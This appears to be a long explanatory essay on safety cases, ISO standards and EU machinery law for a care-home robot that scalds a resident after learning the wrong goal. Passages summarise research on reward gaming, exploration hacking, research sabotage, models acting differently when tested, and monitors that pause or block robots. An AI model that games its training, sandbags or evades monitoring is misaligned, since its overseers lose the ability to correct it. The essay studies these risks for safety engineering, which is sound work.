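| Test | Intended goal: a drink she can manage | Wrong goal: a cup in her hands, fast | Wrong goal: a closed-hand signal |
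|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse with steady hands takes the cup | Lets go | Lets go | Lets go |
| A mannequin's shaking hands close around the cup | Keeps hold and fetches a lid | Lets go | Lets go |
| The resident points to the table beside her | Puts the cup on the table | Puts it in her hands | Puts it in her hands |
| A rubber clamp squeezes the cup in an empty room | Keeps hold | Keeps hold | Lets go |

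The shaking hands and the table can reveal either of the two wrong goals. The clamp shows which one the robot has, which is useful because each needs a different repair.

Developers also need to show how the robot responds to instructions. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) offer two reusable argument templates and apply them to SimLingo, a driving system. One supports the claim that the vehicle rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. To identify safe instructions, they extend a standard automotive hazard analysis, which normally covers only hazardous events. The second template would be valuable in the care home, because a robot that refused to serve any hot drinks would not meet its claim.

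Neither template deals with the scald directly. "Bring her a hot drink" is a safe instruction, and the robot was right to accept it. The danger came from how the robot carried it out, so the safety case would need another claim about how the robot carries out instructions it accepts. The SimLingo case also covers only simulated driving, and Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and adversarial instructions for later work.

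Training records could provide another kind of evidence. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its results. Under the guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding models that get high scores in unintended ways, and should track whether models recognize that they are being tested. For the tea robot, similar records would list every training handover that scored well even though the tea spilled. A long list would strongly suggest that the score was wrong.

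OpenAI's guidelines cover only training, not deployment. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI models as in aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

### A proof of honesty and what it would need from a robot

The most ambitious attempt at a goal claim is Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. It proposes training the agent through debates in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and are rewarded according to a human judge's decision. This is meant to make lying a losing strategy, so that the agent learns to be honest.

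The developer would have to defend four steps:

1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best possible strategies.
2. A system that plays this way makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate below a limit, ε.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The last step requires a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions do little damage. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost and k the delay before retraining, counted in decisions. With a perfect training objective, the total shortfall after T decisions, compared with an aligned system, grows no faster than

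ρ k √T

Dividing by T gives an average shortfall of ρk/√T per decision. This falls below ρ, the largest possible shortfall on a single decision, only when T is greater than k². If the tea robot makes 40 handovers a day and its developers retrain it weekly, k is 280 and k² is 78,400. Ignoring the formula's unspecified constant factor, the guarantee would add no information for more than five years. With daily retraining, k is 40 and that period falls to 40 days. But the care home would then get a new version of the robot every morning, and the previous day's test results might not apply to it.

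The size of ρ matters just as much. If the tea is lukewarm and the cup has a lid, a bad handover may at worst wet a sleeve, which the home can tolerate some of the time while the robot learns, but with tea at 90 °C the worst result is a serious burn. Developers who make the drink cooler therefore strengthen the inability claim and also make the goal claim easier to defend.

Other parts of the sketch would be hard to transfer. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that involve value judgments, but a care home raises many of these, such as whether the robot should bring sugar to a resident with diabetes who insists on it. Debaters could probably examine a planner's written plan, but a VLA produces a stream of hand positions, and it is not obvious how they would debate those.

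The sketch also depends on unfinished research. For example, developers would need to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make a strong alignment argument from their sketch yet, though they are hopeful about improvements. The sketch is a good guide to what developers would have to show about a robot's goals, but no robot developer could use it as evidence today.

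### Monitors and staff catch departures in time

Suppose the gripper takes 0.3 s to open and a monitor takes 0.5 s to assess the handover. The robot would let go of the cup before the monitor could stop it. To support the detection claim, the developers would have to keep the gripper closed until the monitor approves the handover, then deliberately include bad handovers in trials and count how many the monitor stops.

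A change that develops over months, for example through repeated retraining, requires different evidence. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI recommends live monitoring that can alert a person and automatically pause a training run, along with tamper-proof records of the agents' activity. Such records would help a care home investigate near misses.

Pausing is a weaker safeguard for a robot that may be holding hot tea. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that it relies heavily on isolating models during research because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It expects alignment to matter more as models gain broader access. A robot that hands drinks to residents already has broad access in this sense, so its developers would need their best evidence about its goals before its first shift.

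A safety case also has to cover what happens when the robot leaves its operating domain. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG) whole-system approach for both narrow and general-purpose AI. According to the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, the York research center behind the approach, it covers whether a system can operate safely within *and beyond* its defined context. For the tea robot, the safety case would have to state what the robot does if a nurse sends it upstairs, and who notices.

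### Can anyone show what a robot's goal is?

A critic can object that no accepted test reveals a model's goal, so the claim about the goal will always be weaker than the claims around it. *Safety Cases* (2024) supports this objection. It rates sixteen example arguments about advanced AI on how soon developers could make them, how much confidence they could provide, and how well they would work for very powerful systems. None of the arguments it charts gets the top rating on all three.

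Every available type of evidence about a robot's goals has a weakness. Behavioral tests cover a limited number of situations, and a model may behave differently if it recognizes a test. A planner's written reasoning may not match what the VLA does. A model that behaves well as a chatbot may not behave well when it controls a robot. The Physical AI Safety Institute reports that in one experiment Claude, Anthropic's AI model, photographed confidential material at a user's request while steering a robot, although it refuses to reveal a user's secrets in text.

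Looking inside the model would be more direct. The Institute's own researchers found that some concepts a model learns from images and language survive its training as a VLA and are associated with reasoning about behavior. If researchers could find a representation of "this person cannot hold the cup" and show that it affects the gripper, they would have a kind of evidence that handovers cannot provide, however many are run. But the Institute says that researchers still don't understand well how these concepts combine with the robot's actions. It also warns that many of the methods may not work on newer designs that generate movements in a separate component.

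Defenders can reply that a care home needs only a modest claim. The developers have to show that, with these residents and these drinks, the robot does not let go of the cup until the person can hold it. They do not have to describe everything the model might pursue. Buhl and colleagues add that several independent arguments might make a decent safety case even if each one has flaws.

The modest claim about goals is worth making, because tests with shaking hands could have exposed the tea robot's goal before anyone got hurt. But for now the claim mostly summarizes how the robot behaved in tests, and extending it to untested situations is partly a guess. Even with good evidence for the claim, a care home should keep the lids and the cooler dispenser.

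### Arguments written to reach a conclusion

Safety cases also invite confirmation bias. The people who write one usually work for the company that wants to sell the robot, and they know what the top claim has to be before they collect any evidence. Feakins and colleagues call the bad version "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision somebody has already made. They report a similar criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse about risk and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

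Feakins and colleagues reply that this is a fair criticism of safety cases written at the end of development. Developers who finish the tea robot and then discover they tested it only on steady hands have a strong incentive to argue that steady hands are good enough. If they had written "must work with shaking hands" before training began, they would have had to collect different data.

Starting early helps, but the developers still choose what to look for. Defeaters make that choice a little harder to abuse, especially if the developers write down before testing that releasing a single hot cup into shaking hands would refute the claim about the robot's goals. A separate team with access to the robot and the authority to delay its release should also look for defeaters.

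There is little direct evidence that these precautions work for AI. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in GSN. This shows that the method is well established, but not that it prevents accidents or would work for a robot with learned goals. Agreement among the York proposals is also weaker support than it looks, because Ibrahim Habli co-wrote SACE, the BIG argument and *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

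### A smaller job for the robot

If the goal claim is too hard to support, the developers can narrow the operating domain until they can support it. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) points out that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so a narrower context means the argument has less to cover.

Suppose the robot serves four kinds of drink in three kinds of cup to 20 residents, each in one of five positions. That makes 1,200 combinations, and testing each one ten times, at two minutes a trial, would take one robot 400 hours. Now suppose the robot may handle any pair of 300 kinds of household object around the same residents in the same positions. That makes about 4.5 million combinations, and testing them the same way would take 170 years.

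Completing all the trials wouldn't *prove* the goal claim, because a resident might do something that isn't on the list. To get proof, the developers could replace the planner with a short program that lets the robot take a lidded cup from a cool dispenser to a named chair and do nothing else. They could then use methods like those of Yan and colleagues to prove that the program never orders any other action. Anyone could read the program's goal, but the developers would still have to test the VLA that moves the hand.

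Buhl and colleagues restrict their research agent about as severely. It works in an offline data center for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a report. The developers then reset the data center. A care home can also limit a robot's tasks, but it can't undo what the robot does to a resident.

The main drawback is that the robot is less useful. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes the industry's aim as robots that people can put in a new environment and ask, in ordinary language, to do long and varied tasks. A robot that only carries cool drinks to named chairs falls well short of that. It leaves most of the nurse's work to the nurse and may not earn back its price.

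The boundary also needs enforcing. When only one nurse is on duty at night, somebody will ask the robot to fetch a hot-water bottle. Refusing would leave the resident cold, but agreeing would take the robot outside the conditions covered by its developers' argument. The developers could extend the domain to include hot-water bottles, but they would need new tests to support the goal claim because their existing evidence comes from tests with tea.

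## How far current standards and law reach the robot's decisions

Suppose the tea robot's manufacturer wants to sell it to care homes in Europe. Two views of the existing rules are each partly right. An engineer who trusts certified limits or hazard analysis might say that the rules already require the manufacturer to deal with scalding drinks, whatever the robot is trying to do. People who want robots to judge actions in context, or want developers to argue about goals, are more likely to say that committees wrote the rules for machines without goals.

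Manufacturers must follow the law, but standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires them. Among machinery standards, type A standards set out principles for all machines, type B standards cover one aspect of safety or one kind of safeguard, and type C standards cover one kind of machine. If a type C standard conflicts with a type A or type B standard, the type C standard takes precedence, according to the draft of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*.

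### Misuse by people

ISO 12100 is the type A standard for assessing and reducing the risks of machinery. Certifico's *Essential Health and Safety Requirements* lists it beside the opening requirements of the EU's new machinery law. Under ISO 12100, designers should consider a machine's intended use and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the designer did not intend but that can result from predictable human behavior.

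Foreseeable misuse covers some of the ways a robot gets a bad goal. If the manufacturer sells the robot only for serving drinks, a night nurse who sends it for a hot-water bottle is misusing it in a predictable way. A visitor who orders it to scald someone is also misusing it, though the manufacturer might dispute that this was foreseeable.

Nobody misused the robot that scalded the resident. The nurse asked a drinks robot for a drink, but the robot had learned its goal from staff with steady hands. ISO 12100 still requires the manufacturer to assess the risk of scalding, because hot tea and frail residents are both part of the intended use. However, the standard's concept of misuse won't lead the manufacturer to the learned goal.

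### A factory standard that excludes the care home

The current standard for industrial robot applications is ISO 10218-2, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025). Its scope, as given in BSI's *Robotics safety requirements industrial robot applications and robot cells*, excludes the healthcare of a person, consumer products, and service robots that the public can access. It also excludes hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access, and most care-home residents are non-working adults.

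Engineers may well use this standard's separation distances and contact limits for a care-home robot, but meeting them would not show that the robot complies with a standard meant for care homes.

ISO 10218-2 also excludes hazards from loads that are dangerous by nature, and gives molten metals and acids as examples. Scalding tea arguably belongs in this category. If so, a robot carrying it in a factory canteen could comply with the standard, but the manufacturer would have to look elsewhere for rules about the tea.

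### The clause on incorrect decisions

The tea robot fits much better under ISO 13482, the type C standard for robots that help people in daily life. The standard, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people, for users of any age or capability. Accenture's summary of the standard lists fetching drinks as an example of what mobile servant robots do.

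Robot safety standards deal with more than force, speed and broken parts. Before VLAs existed, an international standard recognized that a robot can hurt someone by deciding badly. Clause 5.12 of that standard is headed "Hazards due to incorrect autonomous decisions and actions" (ISO, 2014).

The clause's scope depends on what counts as an incorrect decision. Releasing the cup was incorrect if the test is what happens to the resident, but correct if the test is the manufacturer's specification and that specification doesn't mention tremors. The first reading covers robots with wrong goals as well as those with false beliefs, and is surely more sensible for a safety standard, but it requires somebody to decide which outcomes are acceptable for which residents.

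Accenture reports that manufacturers who comply should reduce the chances of "bad" decisions. This is a much looser requirement than the PL d rating that industrial protective stops must meet.

Two companion ISO reports help manufacturers apply the standard. The one on test methods gives procedures and pass/fail criteria for physical hazards, such as the voltage on parts that a user can touch. The manufacturer chooses the tests and their parameters based on its own risk assessment, so it will not test for shaking hands if the assessment overlooks them. The second report includes worked examples and guidance on how autonomy affects risk assessment.

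### The revision of ISO 13482

ISO circulated a draft of the new edition for voting from August to November 2024. It keeps a clause on the subject, now numbered 4.12 and headed "Autonomous decisions and actions". The word "incorrect" is gone. If the committee intended this to widen the clause, it could also cover decisions that are harmful even though they match the specification.

The draft's clause on autonomous decisions has the same parts as most of its other clauses: inherently safe design, safeguarding, information for users, and verification and validation. Verification and validation matters most here because a test of the robot's decisions would go there. In the 124-page draft, the clause begins on page 34 and the next one begins on page 35. Robot motion gets about eight pages, and a binding annex on the performance of safety functions gets about seventeen. A page or so leaves little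 room for test procedures, though a short clause can still set strict requirements.

The draft also drops robots that carry people and adds requirements on cybersecurity and on robots that use elevators. Under emissions, it has a subclause on extreme temperatures. In the tea example, that subclause could be more useful than the one on decisions, because a temperature limit works whatever the robot decides.

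In June 2026, ISO still listed the new edition as a final draft in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition remained current.

### Standards still in preparation

About 7,000 full-size humanoid robots were sold in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures reported in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Most humanoids still do specialized jobs and often need a person to operate them remotely. The federation lists safety standards among the obstacles they face.

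ISO 25785-1 is meant to deal with the risk that a humanoid falls on the resident and injures her. It will cover industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on two legs, four legs or wheels, and so can fall over when the power goes off. The standard groups robots by this physical property, not by what they decide to do. ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish it around May 2028.

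Several other documents touch on the problem:

- IEC 63682 will set particular safety requirements for robots in households and similar places. The British standards body released it as a draft for comment in January 2026, under the title BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026).
- ISO 25874 is to collect requirements that industrial and service robots have in common. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* was only at its second working draft in April 2026, and ISO excludes from it the service robots that ISO 13482 already covers.
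- ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives guidance on using AI inside a safety function, and on protecting people from AI-controlled equipment with conventional safety functions. As a technical report it contains no requirements, and TS 22440 is meant to follow it with some. Both start from safety functions, and handing someone a drink isn't one.
- UL 4600, an American standard written mainly with self-driving vehicles in mind, asks developers for a safety case instead of setting a pass mark. It comes closest to the fourth position, but it leaves the developer to decide whether to make a claim about goals.

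At the end of February 2026, China announced a national system of standards for humanoids and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a body. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, relaying Chinese state media, reports that the system has six parts. One covers the robot's "brain", including how developers train and deploy models, and another covers safety and ethics over the whole life cycle. Including training is promising because robots can learn wrong goals in training, but how much it helps will depend on the individual standards.

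### What EU law will require

The EU's new machinery law applies from 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's compliance guide, *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Until then, manufacturers sell under a 2006 directive, and the new law will not apply to robots they lawfully put on the market before that date. A care home that buys a robot in December 2026 may therefore own one that meets only the old rules.

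The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) opens with recitals, which explain the law's purpose and help courts interpret it but are not binding by themselves. According to the recitals, the old directive has gaps in its coverage of AI and robotics, and the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover risks that may arise because the machine's behavior is *intended* to evolve as it operates with varying levels of autonomy.

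Read narrowly, the recital does not cover the tea robot, because the robot's behavior didn't evolve after the sale and nobody intended the goal it learned. The manufacturer would still struggle to use this as an excuse, since the general duty to assess risks also applies to a machine's behavior on its first day.

One binding requirement in Annex III applies more directly to the robot's decisions than anything in the recitals. It prohibits control systems that operate with some autonomy, and whose behavior or logic can evolve, from making the machine act beyond its *defined task and movement space*.

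Everything then depends on how the manufacturer defines the task:

| Defined task and space | Was the scald outside them? |
|---|---|
| Help the residents, anywhere in the building | No |
| Serve drinks on the ground floor | No |
| Serve drinks below a set temperature on the ground floor | Yes, because the tea was too hot |
| Give each resident a drink she can hold safely, on the ground floor | Yes, because she couldn't hold it |

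An engineer can enforce the third definition with a thermometer. The fourth describes the goal that everyone wanted, but checking it requires the kind of judgment that the robot lacked. The first is closest to what developers of general-purpose robots want to sell, and under it the requirement rules out almost nothing.

The legal definition of machinery raises a similar difficulty. The European Union's machinery regulation defines it as linked parts, at least one of which moves, joined together for a specific application, meaning the well-defined operations the product was designed for. A press has a specific application, but a robot that people can ask to do anything has one only if "do what people ask" counts. A regulator would be reluctant to let such a robot escape the law for lack of a specific application.

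### The tea and the retrained robot under EU law

The law covers the temperature of the tea more directly than the robot's goal. Annex III of the regulation requires manufacturers to take steps to eliminate any risk of injury from contact with parts or *materials* at high temperatures. Tea at 90 °C is such a material, at least on a natural reading. The requirement applies regardless of the robot's goal, and dispensing the tea at a lower temperature would satisfy it.

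The same annex requires that nothing the machine is holding fall if the power or the network connection fails, so the tea robot must keep its grip on the cup when the Wi-Fi drops. No comparable requirement covers a robot that lets go of the cup on purpose.

Anyone who changes a machine digitally, such as by retraining it, must assess its conformity again if the manufacturer did not foresee the change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs significant new protection. If the manufacturer did foresee the update, the original risk assessment should already have covered it. For a robot whose developers plan to retrain it every month, this means assessing models that do not exist yet. The manufacturer could promise to run the same tests on each new model, but it can't know in advance which new tests a model will need.

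The law also treats software that performs a safety function as a safety component if a company sells it independently. A separate monitor that keeps the gripper closed while the drink is too hot would qualify. The vision-language-action model (VLA) that chooses when to open the gripper probably would not, but the law still covers it as part of the robot.

The regulation excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, most of which other EU laws cover. It is unclear whether a humanoid in someone's kitchen counts as a household appliance, as a washing machine does. If it does, the same robot could come under different laws in the care home and in the resident's daughter's house.

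The EU's AI Act adds further requirements. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) complained that its overlap with the EU's machinery rules creates confusing, tangled requirements. The 2026 Omnibus has since amended the AI Act, so some of the details behind that complaint may have changed. The machinery requirements described above don't depend on how the AI Act classifies the robot.

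### The critics' case

Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, thinks the revision of ISO 13482 postpones the hard problems it recognizes. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), he says the standard and its guidance acknowledge incorrect autonomous decisions but don't provide binding criteria, test methods or enforcement for hazards that come from how a person and a robot affect each other.

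The magazine's introduction goes further, reporting that the update provides no limits or testing methods for the complexities of human-robot collaboration. That is too broad if it includes physical hazards, since the 2024 draft has binding performance requirements for safety functions and an example of how to evaluate braking distance. Lee's narrower claim is more convincing, and it applies well to the scald. The safety of releasing the cup depends on the resident's hands, so it can't be determined by measuring only the robot.

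Lee also asks whose gait and whose idea of acceptable risk the committees treat as normal. He says that older adults, often the main intended users of care robots, are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. Safety engineering has taken a narrow group as the norm before, since the contact limits for industrial robots are based on tests with healthy adults. ISO's robotics committee shares its documents with committees on assistive products and on technology for assisted living. This helps somewhat, but a resident with a tremor might have pointed out the problem with the cup early on.

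Lee objects to narrowing the robot's job, arguing that a robot that is safe only in standardized rooms with healthy adults isn't really a domestic humanoid. This objection is weaker for a care home, which can restrict the robot's tasks and rooms while keeping frail residents in scope, and whose staff know who those residents are.

Perlo and colleagues list misspecified goals, misaligned behavior and a lack of semantic understanding among the causes of accidental harm from robots. They think existing rules for robots are poorly suited to systems that are highly autonomous and learn continuously, and they recommend mandatory testing and certification. Fazl Barez, one of the co-authors, argues elsewhere for physical brakes and keep-out zones. The two proposals are compatible, since a certification scheme could require the brakes.

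In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) report for a study group of the engineering association IEEE that the current standards framework was never meant for humanoids and that extending it will not be enough. They name three gaps: how to classify humanoids, measure their stability, and guide their interaction with people. They consider stability the most serious, because the average humanoid weighs 66 kg and may fall on a toddler. The group does not list wrong goals as a separate gap, but it warns that a humanlike body leads people to expect more understanding than the robot has. For example, a nurse may wrongly expect the robot to notice a tremor.

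Research has a similar emphasis. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, with less attention to standards and cybersecurity. A committee writing a test for a robot's decisions would have less research to draw on than one writing a test for collisions.

### The standards makers' reply

Carole Franklin directs standards development at the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade group. According to ZDNet Korea, she describes standards as voluntary rules based on openness and consensus. She says they aren't law, but a company has little choice about following one once its customers or a regulator demand certification. She also considers three years to develop ISO 25785-1 fast for her field. Committees review each ISO standard at least every five years.

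The need for consensus explains much of what the standards contain. Franklin says that the experts found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, given the variety of arms, legs and wheels, so they settled on robots that fall over without power. It would be harder to agree on whether a robot pursued an acceptable goal than on whether it fell over, which anyone can check. A committee that insisted on settling the question of goals first might publish nothing for years.

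ISO 13482 is reviewed every five years, but no new edition appeared in the twelve years after 2014, and the revision was still awaiting approval about nineteen months after voting on the 2024 draft closed. Developers can retrain a robot many times in that period. ISO now has a working group on datasets for humanoids, which Franklin expects to open the discussion of data standards for safe and reliable AI. A practical first rule would require training data for care robots to include people with tremors.

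### Which rules cover a wrong goal

For the main instruments, the answers are as follows.

| Instrument | Does it cover the care-home robot? | Does it mention the robot's decisions? | Does it set a test for the robot's goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 12100 | Yes, through general risk assessment | No, its concept of misuse concerns people | No |
| ISO 10218-2:2025 | No | Not relevant to a care home | No |
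| ISO 13482:2014 | Yes | Yes, in clause 5.12 | No, its companion tests cover physical hazards |
| ISO 13482, final draft | Yes | Yes, in clause 4.12 of the 2024 draft | It has a place for one, but Lee finds no binding test |
| ISO 25785-1 | No, it is for industrial robots | Its stated concern is falling | Not yet written |
| Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Yes, from January 2027 | Indirectly, by limiting the task and movement space | No, the manufacturer has to choose one |

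Of these, only ISO 13482 treats a robot's bad decision as a hazard under its own heading, and none gives a method for checking whether a robot has learned the right goal. A manufacturer could comply by adding lids and a cooler dispenser, which would protect the resident. It could also comply by testing the robot on a few steady-handed volunteers and recording that its decisions were satisfactory. To object, an inspector would first have to think of the tremor and then rely on the general duty to assess risks.

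## Whether limits on force, speed and space bound the harm

A certified limit holds whatever a robot is trying to do, but it bounds the harm only if the robot's own motion is the main thing that can hurt someone. In the tea example, the main hazard is the heat in the tea, which the robot can spill just by opening its fingers. A 250 ml cup at 90 °C is 55 °C hotter than skin at 35 °C, and warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.19 kJ, so 0.25 × 4.19 × 55, or about 58 kJ, of heat could flow into the resident. That is some 36,000 times the energy of a blow to the chest at the contact limit worked out earlier, which is about 1.6 J.

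### Why the heat in the cup doesn't measure the burn

This comparison shows where the energy is, but not how badly anyone gets hurt. Burns depend on how hot the living skin gets and for how long. A 150-liter bath at 38 °C holds about 1,900 kJ relative to the same skin temperature, over 30 times as much as the tea, yet scald-safety material from the Town of Payson in Arizona gives 38 °C as a safe bathing temperature.

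Log (2017), in *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing*, calculates this with a damage index,

Ω = ∫ P exp(−ΔE / RT) dt

where T is the absolute temperature at the base of the outer skin layer, R is the gas constant, and P and ΔE come from burn experiments in the 1940s. The integral runs for as long as T is at least 43 °C. With these constants, each extra degree at around 55 °C roughly doubles the rate of damage. The share of cells that survive is e^−Ω.

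Log modeled a small spill of hot water that just soaks 1 mm of cotton on the thigh. At 80 °C the damage index is 0.227 and about 80% of the cells survive, which is below the threshold for even a superficial burn. At 90 °C the index is 4.267 and about 1% survive. The hotter water holds only about 22% more heat relative to skin temperature, but the index is about 19 times as high.

Tables of scald times assume that skin stays in contact with water at a constant temperature. The figures below come from Payson, for healthy adults, and from *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital*, which cites a 1947 study.

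| Water temperature | Payson: time to scald | Hospital paper: time to burn |
|---|---|---|
| 68 °C | 1 s | – |
| 60 °C | 5 s | 3 s for a second-degree burn, 5 s for a third-degree burn |
| 55 °C | – | 20 to 30 s for a deep second-degree burn |
| 52 °C | 1 min | – |
| 48 to 49 °C | 5 min | 9 min for a second-degree burn |

These times look much worse than Log's result for 80 °C because a thin layer of water in cloth cools as it heats the skin. A whole cup spilled in a seated person's lap is somewhere between the two cases. Log warns that spilling more than the cloth can hold causes worse burns at lower temperatures.

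Care-home residents are also more vulnerable to burns than healthy adults. US federal guidance, as summarized by the care providers' association LeadingAge Ohio, lists thinner skin, reduced sensation, slower reactions and dementia among the reasons. In Log's model, removing the wet cloth after 2.5 s halves the damage from an 85 °C spill, but a resident with a tremor may not be able to remove it that quickly.

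### Five ways for a gentle robot to do serious harm

Hot tea is one case of a robot releasing energy that was already in the room. A robot can also cause serious harm in at least four other ways without pushing hard, moving fast or coming too close.

| Route | Example | Existing limit that would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing energy stored in the surroundings | The robot runs a bath at 60 °C for a resident who can't climb out | A mixing valve on the bath, but no limit on the robot |
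| Combining or giving substances | It pours bleach into a bucket that holds an acid cleaner | None on the robot; a lock on the cleaning cupboard might |
| Moving or removing things people rely on | It tidies a walking frame out of reach of the bed | None |
| Failing to act | It passes a resident who has fallen, because its task is the laundry | None |
| Harmless steps that add up | It brings a painkiller each time she asks, six times in a day, when the limit is four | None on the robot; a locked dispenser that counts doses might |

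Existing classifications mostly sort hazards by what does the damage. *HazardArena* (2026), for instance, uses seven categories, drawn partly from ISO 13482: food, property, chemical, privacy, fire, personal and electrical hazards. These categories are useful for building tests, but harms in the same category can arise by different routes, as when a fire starts because a robot lit a candle or because it ignored one that was already burning.

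**Stored energy** makes the robot's own strength almost irrelevant. Turning a stove knob might take 5 N over 1 cm, which is 0.05 J of work, but a 2 kW ring then releases 1.2 million joules in ten minutes. Barez wants keep-out zones and a physical brake, but gives an example of harm they would miss. Pouring from a kettle involves the same tilt, flow rate and trajectory whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A keep-out zone would help if it covered the water as well as the arm. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot moving a lamp whose cord has caught on a glass pitcher. The cord drags the pitcher off the table, though the arm never touches it.

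**Substances and misplaced objects** can hurt people after the robot has left, when a separation distance no longer applies. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six AI models on ordinary instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. In one task, the robot is asked to clear a cutting board, and the only free place for the knife is a child's toy box. In another, it must mix a solution from two bottles that turn out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. When the models controlled a simulated arm, they carried out the hazardous action in 47% of trials across the eleven tasks. The three open-weight models did this much more often than the others. The arm's software could plan around collisions, but that could not prevent these harms, because a robot can put a knife in a toy box without hitting anything.

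**Failing to act** is the hardest route to harm to cover with limits, because a limit forbids motion and the fallen resident needs the robot to act. *IS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of household tasks, requires its safety guidelines to be positive instructions, such as moving electrical devices away before pouring water. A robot that obeyed every prohibition could still leave a phone beside the cup. Tsai and colleagues add that cancelling a task doesn't undo it, so a robot that abandons a delivery still has a full container to put down safely.

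When harm builds up over several steps, preventing it requires a record of what has already happened. A force limit can't prevent an overdose, because handing over a sixth painkiller takes no more force than handing over the first. The safety rules that Zhu and colleagues give their robot planner include tracking heating, previous doses and allergies across the whole interaction.

A motion limit can even cause harm. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 s, tilting the water by 22.3° and spilling it. When the controller accounted for the liquid, the arm took 0.87 s to stop and tilted the water by only 5.3°. Defenders of certified limits can easily answer this by assuming that the robot is always carrying a full cup. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 22 cm in the extra 0.14 s, so the robot would have to begin stopping slightly earlier.

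### Limits on more than motion

Defenders can make a similar reply to most rows of the table. Certified limits can cover more than force, speed and distance. Engineers can also cap the temperature of anything the robot carries, lock up dangerous tools, forbid certain objects and keep the robot out of certain rooms.

Care homes already rely on one such limit. Where vulnerable people can get into a bath or shower and the scalding risk is significant, HSE's *Hot and cold water systems* requires a thermostatic mixing valve that keeps the water at or below 44 °C. The valve protects against scalding whether a forgetful nurse, a confused resident or a robot runs the bath, and whatever the robot's goal is. It does not protect against hot water from another source, such as a kettle that the robot carries to the bath.

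There is also some evidence that such caps work. The hospital paper cites a study from New South Wales that found fewer tap-water scalds after the state set a 50 °C maximum for new sanitary fixtures. The hospital aims for at most 45 °C, with a cut-off at 50 °C, but some staff complained that water from certain outlets was too hot, so somebody has to keep checking the valves.

### What a temperature cap does for the tea

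The right temperature limit for hot drinks is harder to choose, because people like them hot. Ristenpart, Cotter and Guinard (2022), in *Impact of beverage temperature on consumer preferences for black coffee*, analyzed 3,186 tastings at 56 to 71 °C. Acceptance was highest at 58 to 66 °C. At 56 °C, 12% of ratings were "somewhat too cold", and these complaints disappeared only at about 70 °C.

If the robot may carry nothing hotter than 44 °C, the same cap as for the bath, it can hardly scald anyone with a drink, since burns begin at about 43 to 44 °C. But a drink at 44 °C is 12 °C colder than the coldest coffee in the study, and few residents would call it hot. At 49 °C, a serious burn takes several minutes, even if the liquid doesn't cool. With staff nearby, a cap at that temperature comes close to a real bound on the harm, but tea would still be 7 °C colder than the coldest coffee tested.

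A cap of 60 °C would satisfy most drinkers. It reduces the heat in the cup from 58 to 26 kJ, and a small splash soaking into clothes would probably do little damage, given Log's result for 80 °C. However, continuous contact with water at 60 °C burns a healthy adult in 3 to 5 s. HSE's *Scalding and burning* lists people who cannot react quickly enough among those at risk, and the resident is one of them. The cap makes a serious scald much less likely but does not rule it out.

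A drink cool enough to sip may still burn someone if a cupful lands in her lap, so a designer who bases a temperature limit on studies of drinking may set it too high. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classes drinks above 65 °C as probably carcinogenic, and Dirler, Winkler and Lachenmeier (2018), in *What Temperature of Coffee Exceeds the Pain Threshold?*, found an average pain threshold of 67 °C, but both figures concern drinking rather than spills.

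The cap restricts the robot more in the kitchen than at the table. Tea brews at about 85 to 93 °C, according to *Serving Coffee or Hot Liquids to Residents*, so a robot that may not carry anything above 60 °C can't carry the teapot. It also can't drain pasta, lift soup off the stove or take a dish out of the oven. A sealed machine could get around this for tea by brewing 156 ml of strong tea at 90 °C and adding 94 ml of water at 10 °C, which gives a full cup at 60 °C. The robot could then serve hot drinks, but it still couldn't cook.

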